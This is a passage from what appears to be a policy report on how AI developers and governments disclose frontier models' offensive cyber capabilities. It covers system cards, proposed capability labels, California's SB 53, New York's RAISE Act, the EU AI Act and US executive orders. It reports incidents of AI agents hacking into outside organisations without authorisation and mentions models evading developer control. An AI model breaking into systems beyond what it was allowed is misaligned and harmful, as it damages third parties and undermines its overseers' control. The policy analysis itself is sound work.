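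Carlini and colleagues had good reason to withhold most of the technical detail, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. But they published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and changing even one letter produces a completely different string. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash to confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

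Until then, a hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious. Professional contractors had checked 198 of the model's flaw reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this held for the rest, the model had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the most severe suspected flaws to its contractors first, so the 198 may not be typical.

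A developer can protect unpatched software and still publish the number of targets, attempts and successes. Anthropic could have published those figures for browsers without naming any browser or flaw.

### Warnings before release

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI discussed in a statement how it was assessing the model's cyber capabilities, said that only a group of testers would get the most advanced capabilities at first, and promised fuller test results in the system card. On release day, OpenAI confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing the attack.

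OpenAI also keeps a public log of changes to the card. By the end of September, it had added results from updated alignment tests and a section on a new product built on Astra. A label could include the same kind of log, so readers could see when and why a developer changed an entry.

Anthropic's most recent warning contained much less information about the model. In an essay on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next model by six weeks so that researchers could strengthen its safeguards. Amodei wrote that without matching safeguards the model was more likely to help bad actors or take unauthorised actions, such as hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, were not yet good enough for a model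 this capable. It had also limited employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January.

Defenders learned from this that a more dangerous model was coming and roughly when, which is more notice than they have had before most releases. But Johnson's report of the essay includes no test result, no comparison with Mythos 5.2 and no description of what the new model can do. A security team could not tell from the report whether to prepare for faster exploitation of published updates, attacks on better-defended networks, or something else. Anthropic could have added a short provisional label with those facts, even if the safeguards were unfinished.

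Amodei also wanted the delay to encourage other developers to call for a larger halt, and he suggested that a federal agency could have the power to decide when companies must pause training. The announcement was therefore partly an argument about policy, though that doesn't make his reasons for the delay untrue.

### Comparing developers' reporting

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compares how large developers test for dangerous capabilities. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records what each company's cyber tests covered and which details of the method the company disclosed. One entry lists eight challenges covering four skills: gathering information about a target, building tools, using them, and avoiding detection. It also notes that the company described its test environment and gave baselines. These details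 are much more useful than a tick showing that a company ran a cyber test.

The institute also compared what companies had promised to publish as of late 2025. OpenAI promised summaries of its capability tests and its reasons for releasing a model. For models at or above its "High" threshold, it also promised an account of the safeguards. Anthropic promised reports on the capabilities and safeguards of the models it deployed. xAI intended to publish benchmark results but might remove details to protect public safety, national security or intellectual property.

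The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai had a written policy of notifying a regulator, but not the public, if tests showed a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Without a published framework, outsiders have no promise to hold a company to, even if it tests its models well. This matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall if its tests missed something.

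In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examines reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether a reader can follow the developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. He argues that where a link is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how it reached its decision. His sample includes cards as old as GPT-4's, so it is weak evidence about the latest ones, but his question is worth asking about any card.

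The Mythos Preview card passes most of this test. In it, Anthropic reports strong results in exploit development, concludes that the model is dangerous in the wrong hands, restricts access, and describes how it will monitor its partners. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirmed that they had worried most about the model's ability to combine several steps into a complete attack.

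The card's cyber section does not give a score at which Anthropic would have decided differently. Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The company may well have been right to restrict access, but outsiders cannot use the card to predict what Anthropic will do if the next model scores slightly lower or higher.

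### Do developers understate what their models can do?

*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) accused large developers of playing down their models' offensive capabilities. The researchers built Cybersecurity AI, an open-source scaffold that lets a model plan an attack, scan a target, exploit its flaws and suggest fixes. It came first among the AI teams in a live hacking contest between AIs and humans, and in the top 20 overall. In other exercises, people without a professional security background used it to find flaws of medium to high severity about as often as experts did. The researchers argued that such results contradict developers' claims that their models have limited security skills.

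Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the security company that created the scaffold, so they benefit if readers believe that ordinary tests miss capabilities that a better scaffold would reveal. They report that the system was up to 3,600 times faster than humans on particular tasks, but the average was 11 times. A human also supervises the system, so part of its success in finding real flaws may be due to that person.

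Their basic point is still sound, and researchers with no stake in the product have found evidence for it. The AI Security Institute found that larger token budgets keep improving results, and AgentFlow's search for better scaffolds uncovered ten flaws in a browser. Opus 4.6 is another example. In March 2026 Anthropic described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and reported that it almost never succeeded at writing exploits unaided in internal tests. An independent security company then showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit the serious FreeBSD flaw with a person guiding it. A label based only on unaided attempts would have understated what a skilled attacker could do with the model.

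None of this shows that developers understate results on purpose. A company testing a general-purpose model will often get weaker results than one that spends months building a scaffold for a single job, and Anthropic's grading errors on Cybench look like an honest mistake. Developers do have a motive to report low scores, because high ones can trigger expensive safeguards. But OpenAI rated Astra at the higher of its two cyber thresholds, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, so the charge of deliberate understatement is less plausible for those two companies now than it was in 2025.

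### Are alarming findings a form of marketing?

Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating how dangerous Mythos Preview was. Reporting that a model is unusually good at hacking also promotes it to security teams, and developers often present safety results and sales material together. For example, in its launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic followed a summary of its alignment tests with praise from customers who had tried Fable early.

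Some evidence supports the sceptics' view. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so this does not show that a small model could have done the same work.

Reports from Anthropic's partners suggest the opposite. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But the partners were also searching harder, with a share of up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and those credits mean they are not fully independent.

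Anthropic's decision to restrict access is better evidence that it believed its warnings, because it gave up sales to most customers. But a sincere company can be wrong, and the attention a restricted launch attracts can help the company sell later models. The AI Security Institute had nothing to sell, so its tests are more persuasive evidence of what the model could do.

Anthropic's test on 7,000 entry points supports Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview's improvement was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. It also achieved ten complete takeovers, while the other two models achieved none. The improvement in finding flaws is large, but modest compared with the improvement in exploiting them. Anthropic designed, ran and graded this test itself. An outside evaluator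 could check the claim about finding flaws by giving Mythos Preview and several older models the same unfamiliar code, scaffold and budget, and counting the confirmed flaws each finds.

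## What disclosure laws require and leave out

Anthropic volunteered most of the detail in Mythos Preview's system card. By the time it gave the model to partner organisations, California law required it to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but a few paragraphs with no test scores would probably have been enough to comply.

A law would serve the same purpose as a capability label if it required developers to publish a model's known offensive capabilities before release, in a form that lets readers compare models. No law in California, New York or the European Union requires all of this.

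| Law | Due by release? | Public? | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, for large developers | A summary, which the developer can redact | No; developers choose their own tests and format |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Yes, for large developers | A summary, which the developer can redact | Not yet, but a new state office could set a format |
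| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers must write it by then, but share it only on request | No | There is a standard form, but it has no entry for offensive capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually; the developer can get a three-week extension | Sometimes, as a summary | Partly; the contents are fixed but the tests are not |

### The gap in California's definition

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "transparency report" no later than the day it deploys the model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Giving the model to a few selected customers also counts as deployment, unless their access is mainly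 for developing or evaluating it.

The main weakness is the definition of "catastrophic risk". A model poses such a risk only if it could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
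- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a model that helps a person with the weapons in the first item, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without human supervision. If a criminal gang used a model to write an exploit and directed an attack on a hospital network step by step, the attack would fall outside the definition even if more than 50 patients died. The FreeBSD exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 produced with a person guiding it would also fall outside, however much damage it could do. Yet the legislature's findings, at the start of the act, list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of malicious use.

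SB 53 doesn't define how much supervision is "meaningful". An attacker might type one instruction and leave the model to steal a database overnight. The developer would have to decide whether that instruction counts as meaningful supervision, and it has an interest in deciding that it does.

The harm threshold also leaves out large losses spread across many incidents. If a model helped to carry out a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. The act includes intangible property, but it is unclear whether a factory's lost sales during a ransomware attack count as "damage to, or loss of, property".

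This gap matters less for the strongest models. The law concerns foreseeable risks, so the harm need not have happened yet, and a developer whose model can take over whole networks unaided would struggle to argue that a billion-dollar attack was unforeseeable. Developers' own safety policies, which the act calls "frontier AI frameworks", may also cover attacks that people direct. But a developer can narrow its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

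SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. For example, a model can repeat a published description of an attack without creating a catastrophic risk under the act. The public source cannot be a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that other models could find the same flaws, would not fit this exclusion. The exclusion also covers only information, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model carries out a well-known attack by itself.

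Another exclusion covers harm involving both a model and other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It would probably apply to the small model in the pipeline built by Riegler and colleagues, because ordinary software did nearly all the work.

In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act sets no standard form, list of tests or token budget. From January 2027, a state department must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but it is not required to do so for the definition of "catastrophic risk".

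### Redactions and false statements

A developer can remove information from its transparency report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

These are sensible grounds for withholding details of an unpatched flaw, but "public safety" could cover almost any offensive finding, and the section does not require anyone to approve a redaction in advance. The duty to explain redactions is still useful, because a reader who sees that a developer removed the results of a network attack test knows that the developer ran it. However, the developer has to explain only what it cuts from the report, so if it writes a vague summary from the start, it does not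 have to explain what the summary omits.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances".

Suppose a tester sees a model take over a simulated network once, and a colleague who never heard about it writes in good faith that the company "found no ability to attack networks unaided". Whether the statement was reasonable would probably depend on whether the company had a proper system for collecting test results before publishing. The exception could therefore push companies to share results internally, which OpenAI failed to do before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

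A developer that leaves out a finding breaks the ban only if the omission makes the rest of the report misleading. The ban also doesn't cover false claims about offensive capabilities too limited to pose a catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer law might. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough that it must produce the full report.

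### What New York could add

New York's RAISE Act requires the same transparency report as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act therefore has the same gap for attacks that people direct. But developers must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

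RAISE also requires large developers to provide a "disclosure statement", which lists the company's names, addresses and major owners but does not describe its models.

The most promising part of RAISE is the office it creates in New York's Department of Financial Services. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can write regulations, which may include "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could use this power to require a label without a new law.

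A modest rule would require developers to present the results they must already summarise in a fixed table, with the model version, number of attempts, token budget and scaffold. Developers would find it hard to argue that this went beyond the office's power. A rule that also covered hacking under human direction would be more useful but riskier, because a developer could point out that the legislature left such attacks out of its definition.

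RAISE applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, but that should include nearly every major commercial model. Once developers had published a label for New York, they would have little reason to withhold it elsewhere, so defenders everywhere could use it.

### Europe's documentation for other companies

Article 53 of the EU AI Act comes closest to De Gregorio's wording. Providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to "downstream providers", the companies that build those models into their own products. The documentation must let these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

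The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes a standard form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers the model's licence, technical specifications, intended uses, training data, energy use and similar matters. A developer could complete every entry without mentioning that the model can break into networks.

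The audience for the documentation is also too small. A bank that builds a coding assistant on a model can ask for the documentation and should normally receive it within 14 days. A hospital worried about attackers using the same model has no such right unless it also builds something with the model. The Code encourages developers to publish the documentation but does not require them to.

Free, open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the act currently puts models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in this category. That is a tenth of the computing threshold in the American state laws. A smaller open-source model specialised for hacking could therefore be exempt.

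### The Model Report

Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55, including testing their models and assessing and reducing the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out in detail how they can do this. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did in July 2025, must show in another way that they comply with the act.

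The Code's definition of "cyber offence" suits a label much better than California's definition of catastrophe. It covers the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making attacks significantly easier for malicious people or significantly more damaging. Its examples include finding flaws automatically, writing exploits and attacking at larger scale. The definition doesn't require the model to act autonomously or the damage to reach a fixed amount, so a developer would have to consider both the gang attacking the hospital and the thousand separate thefts.

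A signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must contain all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each test, the signatory must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the results with other versions of the model, other test settings and, where it makes sense, human performance. These requirements cover most of the label fields proposed earlier.

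The Code also sets a standard for the testing itself, which SB 53 does not. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough computing power for long runs. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

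Developers must include at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model received and produced in each relevant test. Random choice prevents a developer from showing only its mildest examples, but five is not many. If a model did something alarming in 10% of runs, the chance that at least one of the five samples would show it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The AI Office would miss it more often than not. The Code partly makes up for this by letting the Office ask for more samples and requiring developers to submit any transcript that materially affects their understanding of a risk.

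Developers must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The default suggested earlier for a label's expiry is also six months.

The report would be an excellent basis for a public label, but the public may never see it. The AI Office receives it with only the redactions that national security laws require. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary need only describe the results at a high level, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the signatories' safeguards. CSET concluded that this significantly reduces public scrutiny of developers' safety practices.

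There are good reasons to keep sample exploits confidential, but none of them applies to most of the label for Mythos Preview given earlier.

Even the AI Office may not have the test results on release day. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late. The developer must still submit an interim report that justifies the release and describes any major changes in the risks it has found. The interim report does not have to include the detailed test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw them.

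The Code specifies what the report must contain but not which tests companies must run, so officials may receive scores on different benchmarks from different companies, just as readers of system cards may.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

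The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Mills (2026) reports more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, but dates the requests to 1 September. The office has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report problems such as poor documentation.

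In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

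Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never meant the test to reach the real world, and the Commission could answer that the test did reach it. OpenAI's position looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the break-in.

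The outcome matters for labels because, if the exemption covers everything that happens in tests before release, the AI Office may not learn what developers found until it receives the Model Report.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The answers may lead to better safeguards, but companies send them to the Commission, not the public, so they give defenders no new warning.

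### Models in use before release

Both American state laws give officials some information about the models that developers use internally before release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, and New York lets developers submit them confidentially.

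Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. If a developer reports to California every three months, or 13 weeks, and is equally likely to start using a new model at any point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls within the first six weeks of use is 6/13, or about 46%. More often than not, the state would learn about the model no sooner than the public. The state also lets developers propose another reasonable schedule.

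Even when a report is due, the developer has wide discretion over its contents. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. They propose that developers state broadly how an internal model differs from their public ones, including any sudden improvement in offensive cyber capabilities. They also suggest reporting benchmark scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

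*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a single standard for reports that would satisfy requirements in California, New York and the EU. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This is better than reporting on fixed dates, because the report would arrive when the risk changed.

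The EU Code requires the Model Report to describe how the developer has used the model, but the report is due only when the model goes on the market. A model that never goes on the market, like the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, would not need one. Incident reports could fill part of this gap, because the Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach at any stage of a model's life, within five days of learning that the model was involved. In California, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Some other incidents are also reportable, but the state might never receive a report of a break-in that injured nobody.

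### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but members had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would probably give officials the most reliable early information, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see results that had not reached the companies' leaders, such as the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so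 the information it produced would depend heavily on how the regulator ran its evaluations.

A regulator that can block a model needs to see the model's test results but does not need to publish them, so the public might learn only that officials had allowed the release. A label requirement would fit easily into any of these bills, since the regulator would already have the information.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's publication duties could continue. But The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override some state laws. If those included SB 53 and RAISE, developers could lose their main legal duty in the United States to publish anything about these risks. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

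A separate bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the highest rate, the penalty for withholding a required report would reach California's $1 million maximum in four days.

### Whether a label would be compelled speech

An American developer could challenge a compulsory label under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. The government has more room to require disclosure of commercial information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services to prevent deception, as long as the requirement was justified and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts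 have since applied this test to disclosures with other purposes, such as protecting health.

Whether a court upholds a labelling law depends largely on what the law makes developers say. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court ruled that California could not require a cancer warning on the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists and regulators disagreed about whether it causes cancer. A developer could make the same objection to a label that called its model "dangerous" or put it in a government's highest risk tier. A test result such as "took over an undefended simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts" would be much harder to call controversial.

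In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give them to the state on request. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it made companies give opinions about controversial harms. Keeping the reports confidential did not change that conclusion, so a developer might use the same argument against a label that only officials could read.

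This decision could be a bigger problem for SB 53 than for a capability label. SB 53 requires developers to summarise their own assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve opinion, while a label could consist almost entirely of test results. California could reply that the law in that case concerned children's exposure to harmful content, and so pressured companies to restrict lawful speech. Reporting whether a model can break into a network does not create that pressure.

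xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, may show how courts treat disclosure by AI developers. That law requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

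The trade-secret argument is probably weaker against a capability label than against disclosure of training data, because developers already advertise many of their test results but guard their training data closely. The most sensitive part of a label would be the scaffold, because a detailed description could help competitors copy it. A law could require developers to name the type of scaffold and the tools it gave the model, without making them publish its code or prompts.

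The safest disclosure law under the First Amendment would require developers to report what they tested and the results. If a government also wanted to tell the public that a model was dangerous, it could publish that judgement itself.

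## Which findings go to the public, to defenders and to governments

Even a label that contains only test results could help an attacker if it is detailed enough. If a developer announces that its model can break a widely used encryption method, banks know to replace that method and critics can ask for proof, but attackers also learn which method to target.

The conflict is worst when the best proof of an ability is a working attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check an attack like this by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the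 keys. The second attack is a new one on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That result is harder to check, because even a formal proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could describe both. If HAWK had been protecting bank transfers, the same code that convinced the critics could have forged the transfers.

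### How much detail each reader needs

| Detail | Example | Who needs it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability class | "Turns published security updates into working attacks" | Anyone who runs a network, buys a model or regulates one | Knowledge that the attack is possible |
| Success rate and conditions | 3 of 10 attempts, 100 million tokens each, no defenders | Security teams, regulators and critics | An idea of which model to use and what it would cost |
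| Affected software | A named operating system with an unpatched flaw | Its maintainers, and its users once they can do something about it | A place to search |
| Working method | The exploit, or the scaffold that produced it | Maintainers who must reproduce the flaw, and a few evaluators | The attack itself |

Findings lower in the table are more dangerous, and fewer people need them. Nearly everything in the label proposed earlier belongs in the top two rows, so most of it could be public.

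The bottom row covers exploits and scaffolds, which need different treatment. A patch makes an exploit for one flaw much less useful, but a scaffold that finds flaws in any program stays useful after maintainers fix the flaws it found. A developer therefore has reason to keep an unusually good scaffold secret for longer than any single exploit. But some methods are too simple to be worth hiding, such as the one-paragraph prompt that Mythos Preview needed to find serious flaws.

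### From reporting flaws to reporting capabilities

Security researchers already use coordinated vulnerability disclosure for the kinds of findings in the bottom two rows. The finder tells the software's maintainer privately, gives the maintainer time to write a patch, and publishes the details once the patch is out or a deadline has passed. A neutral coordinator can help if many companies use the same faulty code. Without a deadline, a maintainer could leave users exposed indefinitely. Anthropic's deadline for vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview is 135 days.

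This routine does not fully suit capabilities, because no single maintainer can issue a patch that protects everyone from a model that is good at hacking. Thousands of organisations may have to prepare, and whoever finds the capability cannot tell them all in confidence.

In 2024, drawing on interviews with 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed that Congress set up a government office, the "coordinator", to receive reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning those useful for both attack and defence. Developers would have to report what they found. Outside evaluators, independent researchers and whistleblowers could report too, with legal protection. The office would sort the reports by urgency and pass each one to a working group of agencies, companies and other defenders, led by an agency that knew the field.

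In their worked example, a developer notices partway through training that its model has suddenly become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the result and tells the National Security Council. The developer meanwhile tightens security around the model, then works with federal agencies to find and patch flaws in power grids and other systems. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

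The example is invented, and it depends heavily on that year. The scheme helps only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow almost sixfold during that year, so defenders would need a series of updated reports.

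The office would be cheap to run. O'Brien, Ee and Williams estimated an initial budget of about $8 million a year for 15 staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Deciding what to report is the harder problem. Many of the experts complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead cautious companies to send too many reports and others to send none.

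No American office does this job now. When O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to report certain test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

GOLD EAGLE is the nearest thing to the proposed office. The government launched this clearinghouse on 14 July 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). But GOLD EAGLE collects reports of software flaws and coordinates patches. The White House (2026) announcement does not mention reports about what a model can do, so a developer with an alarming test result but no specific flaw would have nothing obvious to send.

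### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a private version of early warning called Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally capable model. About 50 organisations received it, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

The partners found out about their own weaknesses, which they could not have learned from any label. Anthropic restricted the model far more tightly than its system card, which organisations outside the project could still read.

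That division is sensible, but the card helped its readers much less than the model helped the partners. A regional hospital could learn from the card that attacks would soon become easier and still have no way to search its own systems for flaws. Maintainers outside the project had to wait for Anthropic or a partner to report a flaw to them.

Anthropic didn't have full control over who got access, either. When it planned to admit another 70 organisations, the White House opposed the plan. Officials worried about national security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. Limited computing power is a practical reason to keep such a group small. The security argument is harder to judge, because each new partner adds a defender but also another place from which access could leak.

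Early access also has commercial value. If a security company can use the best model months before its rivals do, it can sell a better service. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, raised this concern about a similar group of "trusted partners" that the government planned to create in June.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order that created this group on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text, and its provisions on new models work as follows:

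1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
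4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get the model early.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

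Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without some authority from Congress.

The order does not require anyone to tell the public what the tests found. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under another provision, CISA is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where suitable. That could help some of the organisations that Glasswing left out, but they would still lack an explanation of what to prepare for.

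### What is known about the framework

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that they had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

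Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft, and that the framework excludes open models. If so, the government's main way of learning about offensive capabilities before release does not cover the models that worried De Gregorio most.

In late August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

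The government has also cut back on what it publishes. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release, and in May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to do more of this testing. Officials have since told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carry out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

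Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the export order that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline in June. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and officials reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The centre is a liberal policy group that opposes the administration on much else, and it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But the sequence suggests that a developer would find it hard to refuse such a request. If officials can delay a model because of its test results, the case for publishing at least a summary of those results is stronger.

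### The case for and against a secret label

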